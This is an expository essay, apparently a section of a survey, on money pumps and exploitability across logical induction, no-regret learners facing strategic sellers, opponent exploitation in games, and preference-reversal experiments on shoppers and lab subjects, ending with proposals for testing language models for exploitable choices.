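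But an unexploitable investor doesn't necessarily do well. If the price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the investor who updates correctly gains 0.156 per round. The other two each gain 0.145, because their errors are the same size and nobody is choosing prices to take advantage of them. An investor who ignored the test would be as safe as the one who underreacts, but she would gain only 0.125. She would give up a fifth of the correct investor's gains for protection she may not need.

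The protection also depends on the seller not knowing the test result. If he knew it, he would buy tickets from the underreacting investor at 0.60 after a positive test and sell them to her at 0.40 after a negative one, and she would lose 0.15 per round. An agent that is slow to change its mind is safe from people who know less than it does, but people who have the same information and use it properly can exploit it.

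Von Beringe and Whitmeyer suggest that people may mostly underreact in experiments that tell them all the relevant probabilities because underreacting protects them from exploitation. I doubt this, because they also cite evidence that professional forecasters, households and investors overreact to news, and investors have at least as much reason to fear an exploiter as people in a laboratory. They mention that underreaction may have another advantage, since Epstein, Noor and Sandroni found that underreacting agents eventually learn the truth from repeated evidence, whereas overreacting agents may not. This would help an agent even if nobody was trying to exploit it.

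An agent can also be exploitable in their sense while following Bayes's rule perfectly. Suppose an investor initially gives the drug a 60% chance of working when the correct figure is 50%. After a positive test, Bayes's rule raises her probability to 0.82, so she pays 0.80 for a ticket worth 0.75, and she loses 0.025 per round on average. Like the trader with the wrong odds in Blume and Easley's market, she has consistent beliefs but loses money because they are inaccurate.

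An investor who occasionally misreads the evidence has a similar problem, even if she always ends up at 0.75 or 0.25. If she misreads one in five negative tests as positive, buying tickets at 0.74 loses her an average of 0.044 per round. She gains 0.01 on average when the test is positive but loses 0.49 on average when she has misread it.

### Changing one's mind by thinking

A reasoner can change its mind without observing anything, just by working something out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from arithmetic, so the laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner that hasn't calculated the digit can meet this requirement only by luck.

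Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replace the ban on Dutch books with a weaker one. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner posts its prices, traders buy and sell as many shares as they like, and a slow process proves some more theorems. Let Tᵢ be a trader's purchases and sales on day i, and let W be one way in which the unsettled statements could still turn out. The trader exploits the reasoner if the set of possible values of its holdings,

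{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W still possible on day n },

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader never risks more than some fixed sum, but its possible profit grows for ever. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that can work out its strategy in polynomial time exploits it. (The traders' orders also have to change continuously with prices. Otherwise, no stable price might exist for a statement such as "my price is below 50 cents", which traders would buy below 50 cents and sell at any higher price.)

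Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5. It is $50 ahead after 100 days and $500 ahead after 1,000, so it exploits the reasoner.

The criterion allows any finite loss. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if we completely ruin its beliefs on day 23, for instance by setting every price to zero. A trader who bought a thousand shares that day in an already proven statement would make $1,000 without risk, but only once.

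No reasoner could meet a stricter criterion, because for any list of a thousand digits that are hard to compute, there is a simple trading program with that list written into it. A reasoner that hasn't worked out the digits will lose money to this program. The reasoner can only make sure that the losses stop, by learning from what the slow process proves and recognising patterns in those results.

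The ban on unlimited losses still prevents a logical inductor from changing its mind about a statement forever. If the statement's price kept going below 40 cents and above 60, a trader could buy one share at each low point and sell it at the next high point, making at least 20 cents each time. The ban also prevents the inductor from becoming certain of something without proof. If the price of a statement that nobody can refute fell towards zero, a trader with $1 could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, and so on, ending up with an unlimited number of shares, each of which might be worth $1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in the limit a logical inductor's probabilities obey all the usual laws of probability.

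No one could exploit the investor who ignored the drug test, but a reasoner that ignores proofs can lose an unlimited amount to traders who read them.

To meet the criterion, the reasoner also has to do more computation than the traders it guards against. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that polynomial time isn't crucial to the definition. A stricter limit on the traders gives a reasoner that runs faster but recognises fewer patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and may take a very long time to reach good probabilities. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task. So the theory shows that a limited reasoner can eventually stop losing to a whole class of traders,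 but not that it can do so before running out of money.

### Testing promises

Logical inductors assign probabilities but don't make decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a similar criterion for choices. In each round, an agent picks an option, estimates its reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions.

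Its estimates must not be too high on average in the long run. If eₜ is its estimate in round t and rₜ its reward, the average

(1/T) Σ (eₜ − rₜ)

must approach zero or less as the number of rounds T grows.

The agent must also have good reason to reject a hypothesis. If a hypothesis infinitely often promises a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations in some rounds. Over those test rounds, the sum of the actual rewards minus the promised rewards must go to minus infinity.

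Suppose the agent chooses in every round between 0.6 for certain and a ticket that pays 1 if a very remote binary digit of π is 1. One hypothesis recommends the certain option and promises 0.6. That promise always holds, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and the agent's estimate of its reward must eventually stay at 0.6 or more. Since its estimates can't be too high on average, it must earn at least 0.6 on average. If it can't predict the digits, it must therefore take the certain option nearly every time. If the certain option were worth only 0.4, a hypothesis that recommended the ticket and promised 0.49 would do better than promised, and the agent would learn to take the ticket.

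Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the agent can efficiently identify an option with a guaranteed reward in each round, it will earn at least that much on average in the limit. They interpret this as immunity to schemes for extracting money. But the result allows unlimited total losses, as long as the average loss per round approaches zero. For example, an agent that loses 1 unit in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on will have lost 1,000 units after a million rounds. That is an average of 0.001 per round, and the average keeps falling toward zero as the total grows.

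Such an agent can't avoid all losses of this kind. If a hypothesis always promises 1 and delivers 0, the agent has to keep testing it forever, though less and less often. If it stopped, it would be safe from false promises, but it wouldn't notice if the hypothesis became reliable.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to keep these losses small. The agent's hypotheses bid money for control of it. The winner gains money if it delivers more than it promised and loses money if it delivers less. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance. In round n, for example, the first might receive 1/n, the second a quarter of that, the third a ninth, and so on. With these allowances, the agent's estimates can exceed its rewards by a total of about 12 units in the first thousand rounds and 24 in the first million. The agent needs slightly more computation than its hypotheses, and Oesterheld and colleagues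 prove that less would not be enough. So, like the logical inductor, it has no guarantee against an opponent with equal computing power.

Oesterheld and colleagues' agent doesn't aim for low regret. They consider an adversary who can predict the agent and offers it a choice between a certain 0.5 and a box that contains 1 only if the agent will take the 0.5. An agent that always takes the 0.5 has a calculated regret of 0.5 per round, because the box it passed up contained 1. But the box would have been empty if the agent had chosen it. An agent can achieve low regret here by choosing at random, provided the adversary can't predict its random choices. Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require this, and they show that reducing regret can also reduce the reward an agent earns.

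### Luring a learner

Low regret is still the usual goal for learning algorithms. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* treated low-regret learners as competitors in a market whose outcomes don't respond to their choices. A seller who knows how the learners update can set prices accordingly.

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer who uses a no-regret learning algorithm. Many standard algorithms, including Multiplicative Weights and EXP3, are "mean-based", meaning that they almost never choose an option whose total reward so far is much lower than another's. The paper cites evidence that advertisers' bidding on the search engine Bing is largely consistent with low-regret learning, so the concern is practical as well as theoretical.

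In their main example, the item is worth ¼ to the buyer in half of the rounds, ½ in a quarter of them, and 1 in the rest. We can also think of this as three buyers who arrive at random with these frequencies. Over 1,200 rounds, a seller who always charges the same price can earn at most 300, which he does at a price of ¼, ½ or 1. Suppose instead that he gives the item away for the first 600 rounds and charges 1 in the other 600.

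| Value of the item | Gain in the free rounds | When the buyer stops buying | Loss after the free rounds | Seller's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 75 | Round 800 | 75 | 100 |
| ½ | 75 | At the end | 75 | 150 |
| 1 | 150 | Never | 0 | 150 |

The buyers keep buying as long as the total payoff from buying is positive, so the seller earns 400. With a more complicated series of offers, he can earn almost the full value of the items, which is 600 here. Braverman and colleagues prove that the same series works whatever the buyers' values are. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this to auctions where several mean-based buyers compete for the same item.

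The buyer who values the item at ½ has no regret in the technical sense. His total gain is zero, the same as if he had always refused or always bought. Regret compares him only with someone who makes the same choice in every round, not with someone who takes the free items and then leaves.

But because the buyer could always have refused to trade, low regret guarantees that he can't end up much worse off than if he had never met the seller. The seller can take nearly everything the buyer gains from trading, but can't ruin him, as a money pump could.

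The buyers may even do no worse than they would with an ordinary seller. In the example, they gain 150 in total. They would also have gained 150 if the seller had charged ½ in every round, but he would have earned only 300. His scheme earns him more because it gets the item to buyers who would otherwise have gone without it. If he had charged ¼ in every round, however, the buyers would have gained 300. Braverman and colleagues leave open whether buyers could sometimes benefit from using an exploitable algorithm.

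Braverman and colleagues argue that a buyer who sees the price go up has no way of knowing whether the high price is permanent or an anomaly, so it isn't obvious that he should stop buying. In an invented example, a buyer who reacts faster values the item at ½ and buys whenever the last price he saw was below that. The table compares him with a buyer who goes by his total so far. Both face 1,200 rounds and buy in the first one.

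| Prices | Goes by the total | Goes by the last price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for 600 rounds, then 1 for 600 rounds | 0 | 299.5 |
| 0 and 1 in turn | 0 | −299.5 |

The fast buyer stops after one bad purchase in the first case. In the second, he pays 1 after each free round, then refuses the next free item because the last price was 1. He loses half a unit every other round until he runs out of money. The slow buyer gives up all his gains in the first case but is safe in both. Reacting faster protects a learner from one seller but exposes it to another who can do far more damage.

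A better solution is to hold the slow learner to a stricter standard. In the seller's scheme, if the buyer who values the item at ½ had copied the one who values it at ¼ and left at round 800, he would have kept 50 of the 75 units he gained in the free rounds. Braverman and colleagues construct an algorithm that has low regret relative to how it would have behaved at every lower value, as well as relative to every fixed choice. Against a buyer who uses it, no scheme earns the seller significantly more in the long run than the best fixed price would. The algorithm doesn't have to identify the seller's scheme or react to it quickly. But it has to track more alternatives, so it takes longer to learn, and the seller may earn somewhat more than the best fixed price would while it learns.

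Never bidding above the item's value is a simpler protection, but only a partial one. In the example, the seller can still earn 350 by selling only to bids of at least ½ in the first 400 rounds and lowering the minimum to ¼ after that. The buyer who values the item at 1 keeps paying ½ to the end, because the gains from bidding ¼ would take until then to make up for the rounds in which that bid won nothing.

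Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, extend the question from auctions to games in general. An opponent can always earn about as much against a low-regret learner as by announcing a fixed strategy and letting the learner find its best reply. He can sometimes earn more against a mean-based learner, but not against one with low swap regret, meaning it would have gained little by consistently replacing any one of its actions with another, such as playing B every time it had played A.

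### How far to exploit an opponent

A learner may also want to exploit an opponent's habits. To do so, it has to depart from the strategy that would be safe against everyone, which lets the opponent exploit it in turn.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how adapting is related to being exploitable. The winner of each game gets 1 unit from the loser. Choosing each move at random with probability one third is safe, but it earns nothing on average against any opponent. Suppose a player predicts that her opponent will play rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each.

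| Rock, paper, scissors | Average gain if the prediction is right | Average loss if the opponent knows her strategy |
|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 | 0 |
| ⅓, ½, ⅙ | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| ⅓, ⅔, 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

Always playing paper is the best reply to the prediction. But if she plays rock a third of the time and paper the rest, she cuts her greatest possible loss by two-thirds and keeps two-thirds of the gain. The best strategy depends on how likely it is that her opponent has worked out hers. She should always play paper if that probability is below 1/9, use the mix of paper and rock if it is between 1/9 and 1/3, and play all three moves equally often if it is above 1/3.

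Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) built poker programs on this principle in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*. Each program was designed for an opponent who follows a predicted strategy with some probability and otherwise plays the best reply to the program. They found that these programs could keep most of the profit from a weak opponent while being much harder to exploit than a program that played the best reply to the prediction.

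*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) describes how a player can profit from an opponent's habits without risking an expected loss over the whole match. The player begins with a safe strategy and later risks only what the opponent has given away by mistake. Past winnings alone don't justify a risk, because they may be due to luck. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses all three moves with equal probability never gains anything she can safely risk, because no move against her is a mistake.

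Suppose the opponent also has a fourth move that always loses him 1 unit. Each time he plays it, she wins enough to cover the possible losses from three games with the third strategy in the table, which risks a third of a unit per game. If he never plays it, she must keep choosing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability to stay completely safe, and she gains nothing from his tendency to play rock, even after watching it for a thousand games.

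## What happens when people and language models are tested for exploitable choices?

To exploit someone's choices, a trader has to find an inconsistency and know how much money it could bring in. Economists can use shopping records to find inconsistencies and estimate their value. If a shopper buys one basket of food when she could have afforded another, she presumably likes the one she bought at least as much. Her purchases are inconsistent if she buys each basket when the other is cheaper.

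Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, give an example with two goods, which we can call bread and coffee.

| Week | Price of bread | Price of coffee | What she buys | What it costs | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 bread, 2 coffees | $5 | $4 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 breads, 1 coffee | $5 | $4 |

She spends $10, but the same food would have cost $8 if she had bought the baskets in the opposite order. A trader can collect the difference if he starts with one bread and two coffees in stock. In week 1 he sells her these for $5 and buys the other basket for $4. In week 2 he sells her that basket for $5 and buys the original one back for $4. He ends with his original stock and $2 more.

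The money pump index expresses this profit as a share of what the shopper spent. Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, define it for two purchases as

MPI = [p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₁)] / (p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂)

where p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p. In the example it is 2/10, or 20%. For a longer cycle, they add up the differences all the way around and again divide by the total spent.

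They applied the index to the food purchases of 494 households at four supermarkets in an American city between 1991 and 1993, grouped into 26 periods of four weeks. Of these households, 396 were inconsistent at least once. Nearly all of them had an inconsistent pair of periods, and looking for cycles of three and four periods added only one household. The typical index was about 6%, or $12.80 for a household that spent the average of $213 a month on food.

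The index covers only the periods in a given cycle, so the households could not necessarily have lost 6% of their food budget. If a household spent $213 in every period and had one inconsistent pair of periods with an index of 6%, a trader could take about $26 from it. That is less than 0.5% of the roughly $5,500 it spent over the two years.

Even these small amounts may not reflect real inconsistency. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, but some customers had coupons. When they assumed errors in the recorded prices about as large as the variation in coupon discounts, every violation was small enough for such errors to explain. Their test is biased towards this result, but they had to cut the assumed error to a fifth of that size before the test rejected this explanation in about 5% of cases. They also simulated shoppers who divided their money among products at random. On average,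 only three or four of the 494 simulated households were inconsistent, far fewer than among the real households. Since shoppers with no preferences can pass the test, passing it is weak evidence of good judgement.

A large index can also come from a tiny inconsistency. In another of their examples, scaled up here, a shopper spends $10, $10 and $100 on three occasions. On the first occasion she could have bought the second basket for the same $10, and on the second she could have bought the third basket for $10. On the third she spends $100, although the first basket would have cost $1. The index is $99 out of $120, or 82.5%. But if her budget had been a fraction of a cent smaller on either of the first two occasions, she couldn't have afforded the alternative, and her choices would have been consistent. By an older measure, Afriat's efficiency index, this shopper is therefore almost fully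 rational.

With 26 periods there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, too many to check, so Echenique and colleagues checked only those of up to four periods. In a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show that the average and median index are computationally hard, which makes them impractical for large sets of shopping data.

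### The most a trader could take

Instead of averaging over cycles, Lanier and colleagues calculate the most that a trader could take from all of a shopper's purchases together. The trader sells her every basket when she wants it, but buys the same baskets in whatever order is cheapest for him. If xₜ is what she buys in period t and σ is a reordering of the periods, the total money pump is

TMP = max over σ of Σ pₜ·(xₜ − x_σ(t))

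They prove that this equals the least she could have overpaid for the total utility she got, whichever reasonable utility function she has. The proof uses optimal transport, the mathematics of problems such as assigning bakeries to cafés at the lowest total cost. Here the trader assigns baskets to prices.

The total money pump detects more than the money pump index does, including some behaviour that isn't inconsistent in any ordinary sense. Suppose a woman buys 10 packets of coffee at $1 each, then gets a pay rise and buys 12 packets at $2 each. She spends $34, whereas buying 12 packets at the low price and 10 at the high one would have cost $32, so her total money pump is $2. The money pump index detects no inconsistency, because she couldn't have afforded 12 packets with the $10 she spent the first time. The total money pump is zero only if her purchases fit a utility function in which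 an extra dollar is always worth the same to her, and a pay rise probably changes what an extra dollar is worth to her.

Lanier and colleagues show that if prices and purchases each follow a stable pattern, the trader only has to know how often each price and each basket comes up. He stocks up on each basket when prices suit him and sells from the warehouse. In the long run, his average profit approaches that of a trader who knows every future price and purchase.

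The trader would need a warehouse to store food without spoilage, and he would have to buy at the shelf price and resell at the shelf price to a customer who could just as easily go to the shop. Supplying an average household with its groceries for a month would earn him about $12.80 before expenses, even if every month were part of a typical violation. Echenique and colleagues call the trader in their calculation "a fictional character" and take no position on whether such traders would drive inconsistent consumers out of the market. Both measures therefore give the size of a loss that in practice nobody collects by pumping. The shop keeps the money, though the household may still be worse off for having bought its food at the wrong times.

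### Pumping people on purpose

Experimenters who run money pumps on people have mostly used preference reversals. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic discovered that many people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. A typical pair, in points, follows.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
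| Safe bet | 35/36 | 400 | 100 | 386 |
| Long shot | 11/36 | 1,600 | 150 | 385 |

A transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic shows Lichtenstein confronting a student with his reversal. The student had chosen the safe bet three times out of three, but valued it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. She led him through trades in which he paid 550 points for the long shot, swapped it for the safe bet, and sold that back to her for 401. He saw at once that he was losing, and was 149 points down after one round.

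The student admitted that his answers didn't fit together, but he had trouble deciding what to change. To escape the pump by changing only one price, he would have had to value the long shot at 399 or less, and he said he wasn't willing to part with it for that. He also couldn't honestly say he would be happier playing the long shot. He said he might change something after more thought, but at the end of the interview he still preferred the safe bet.

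The student's pattern of answers is common. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews the experiments. In one by Lichtenstein and Slovic, with real payoffs, 32% of the decisions were reversals like the student's and 5% were reversals in the opposite direction. If people were just careless, the two kinds would probably be more evenly balanced. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding by paying people according to their answers. But people paid this way who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot 70% of the time, compared with 56% for a group paid a fixed amount.

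*Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985) tested what happens when reversals lose people money. As Braga describes the experiment, each person chose between the bets in six pairs and priced all twelve, then repeated both tasks in a second run. One group was told that the experimenters could make any trades consistent with its answers, but not that this could include a money pump. At the end of the run, the experimenters put each person through one round of trades for every pair they had reversed. Someone who chose the safe bet but valued it at $3 and the long shot at $5 lost $2 of real money.

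| | Reversals per person, first run | Second run | Average gap between the two prices, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pumped them | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Pumped after each run | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

Braga concludes that people become less inconsistent after someone has pumped them. Reversals fell by about a third in the pumped group, compared with a ninth in the other group. But the pumped group started with more reversals and ended with almost as many as the other group, so part of its fall may be a return from an unusually high start.

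The effect on money is somewhat clearer. The number of reversals multiplied by the average gap is roughly what each person would lose if a trader exploited every reversal once. This loss fell from about $7.90 to $2.80 in the pumped group and from about $9.10 to $5.70 in the other group. People who had been pumped still reversed more than once in six pairs, but a trader could take much less from them.

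### Learning within two rounds

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made it easier for people to see that inconsistent choices lost them money. According to Braga, they showed 83 people one pair of bets at a time and asked which bet they preferred and what a fair price for each was. If the answers were inconsistent, the experimenters immediately took the person through a round of money-losing trades. They then asked about the same pair again, and repeated the process until the answers agreed.

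Of the 83 people, 29 reversed on the first pair. They stopped after an average of 1.7 rounds. Since the experimenters didn't move on until a person was consistent, the results for new pairs are more informative. Only 5 of the 29 reversed on the second pair, and none on the third.

The design probably explains much of the large difference from Berg and colleagues' results. Chu and Chu's subjects lost money seconds after giving their answers and could try again at once. Their stated prices were used only in the pump, whereas Berg and colleagues' subjects might have to sell a bet at a price linked to their answer, which gave them a reason to state what it was worth to them. In Chu and Chu's experiment, anyone could avoid losing money by pricing the bet they had just chosen above the other one. A person can apply this rule to every new pair without changing their mind about any bet.

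Later work suggests that some people do learn more than this rule. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes experiments in which Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren pumped people and then asked them about hypothetical lotteries, with prizes such as seeing a grizzly bear. Nobody could lose money on these questions, but people's answers were still more consistent, mainly because they put lower values on the long shots. In a later study, Cherry and Shogren found that explaining money pumps with hypothetical examples worked too. People who learned about pumps by either method also tended to put lower values on unlikely prizes when there was no second bet to compare them with.

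People who lower their prices for long shots could be correcting a mistake. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman, whose study Braga also reviews, asked people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum that lay between their two stated prices. In about two-thirds of the reversals the researchers could classify this way, people took the sum over the long shot, although they had priced the long shot above that sum. Only 10% of these reversals came from choices that went in a circle. Most of the money a trader could take from these people would therefore come from their prices.

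A person can also overcorrect. In dollars, the long shot in the table above is worth $3.85 on average. Suppose someone values the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $5, and escapes the pump by lowering her price for the long shot to $2.90. Nobody can pump her with this pair any more, but anyone can buy the long shot from her for $2.90, which is 95 cents less than its average value.

### Refusing to trade

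The subjects in both arbitrage experiments had to make any trade that followed from their answers. Outside the laboratory, the student could have walked away after the first 149 points without changing any of his opinions about the bets. Loomes and colleagues point out that people rarely meet an obvious money pump except in confidence tricks, and that simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, probably protect people from these more than consistent preferences do.

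The experimenters didn't let people refuse trades, so people could stop losing money only by changing their answers or what they actually preferred. The results show that people can quickly learn to give consistent answers when they must trade, but not that they would choose to do so if they could simply refuse, which takes less thought.

Another reason many people who reverse are safe is that they demand more to sell a bet than they would pay to buy it. Suppose a man would sell the long shot for no less than £5 and the safe bet for no less than £3.50, but would pay at most £3 for the long shot. He prefers the safe bet, so his selling prices reverse his choice. But a trader who sells him the long shot for £3, swaps it for the safe bet and buys that back for £3.50 loses 50p. To deal with this problem, Berg and colleagues repeated their experiment with a different way of asking for prices,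 and got much the same results.

### Practice in ordinary markets

Most people buy and sell in markets without anyone pumping them. Loomes and colleagues tested whether this kind of experience is enough. They had 175 students trade a safe bet, with an 81% chance of £4, and a long shot, with a 19% chance of £18. The students traded in groups of five or seven and repeated each auction six times. After every round, they learned the price and whether they had traded. At the end, each student chose between the two bets.

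| | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Selling: chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | 49 | 42 |
| Selling: chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher | 10 | 19 |
| Buying: chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | 39 | 41 |
| Buying: chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher | 10 | 12 |

The total number of reversals rose slightly in both types of auction. The usual kind of reversal became a little less common among sellers, but still outnumbered the other kind by more than two to one.

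Loomes and colleagues explain why traders may learn so little from a market. A mistake hurts a trader only if it leads to a bad trade or prevents a good one. Suppose a seller asks £6 for a bet that is worth £4 to her. If the market price is £3, she keeps the bet, as she should. She misses a good sale only if the price is between £4 and £6, so at any other price she has no reason to change what she asks.

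An earlier experiment with repeated auctions found that reversals became less one-sided. But bidders often move towards the last price they saw, even when it tells them nothing about what a bet is worth to them. That experiment used the second-lowest asking price as the market price, so moving towards it brought asking prices down. Long shots have the widest range of plausible prices, so their prices could fall furthest. Reversals could then become rarer without anyone discovering what they preferred. Loomes and colleagues reduced this problem by using the median price.

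Practice shrank the gap between buying and selling prices, and by the sixth round the gap in market prices was no longer statistically significant for either bet. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily make someone harder to pump. If the man in the example above came to pay up to £3.60 for the long shot and to accept £3.40 for the safe bet, a trader could take 20p from him per round, even though his prices had become more sensible. In the experiment, the buying price for the long shot and the selling price for the safe bet both fell on average, so practice could have made the students either easier or harder to pump.

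### Skill and familiarity

Evidence is mixed on whether more skilled people are less exploitable. In the supermarket data, Echenique and colleagues found smaller violations among richer and better-educated households. Older households had larger violations, so decades of shopping don't seem to remove them, although other differences between older and younger households may explain this result.

Braga describes an experiment by Peter Bohm with finance students and bank employees. They chose between 1,000 Swedish kronor in three months and 1,200 in fifteen months, and stated prices for both. When the payments were hypothetical, between 62% and 81% of those who chose the earlier payment reversed their preference by putting a higher price on the later one. In a group of 32 students who bid for real payments, the figure was 15%, and reversals in the other direction were about as common. Financial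 training alone wasn't enough to prevent frequent reversals. Training and real money together may have been, but the group was small, and Bohm didn't test real payments on people without the training.

Professionals can also be inconsistent in their own trade. Loomes and colleagues cite John List's finding that professional sports-card dealers sometimes value a set of cards less when it includes something extra. List also found that the gap between buying and selling prices was smallest among the most experienced sports-card traders, so experience may remove one inconsistency but not the other.

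### Testing a language model the same way

None of these experiments tested a language model, so we can't tell from them whether models become less exploitable as they become more capable, but they show what a good test would have to measure.

Tests need to measure how much money an agent could lose as well as how often it is inconsistent. Suppose a small model reverses its preference on 30% of pairs, with an average gap of $1 between its prices on those pairs, and a larger model reverses on 10%, with an average gap of $4. A trader who tries every pair once takes an average of 30 cents per pair from the small model and 40 cents from the larger one, even though the larger one is more consistent. A test that looked only for circular choices could miss most of the loss, as it would have for Tversky and colleagues' subjects. Fewer cycles in more capable models would therefore not support the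 prediction that advanced AI will avoid exploitation unless the possible losses fell too.

Tests of language models also need to separate being exposed to a money pump from learning to avoid it. Chu and Chu's subjects remembered the last round, but a model that starts each conversation without a record of earlier ones can lose the same $2 every time. Experimenters would have to compare a model that can see its past trades with one that can't, then try both on new pairs of bets. If only the model with the record improves, a trader can pump it again whenever the record is missing.

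The test must also let the model decline trades. Suppose two purchasing programs both choose the safe bet but price the long shot $2 higher. One accepts every trade that follows from its answers, while the other refuses to buy anything its owner didn't ask for. Both would get the same score on a questionnaire, but a trader could take money only from the first.
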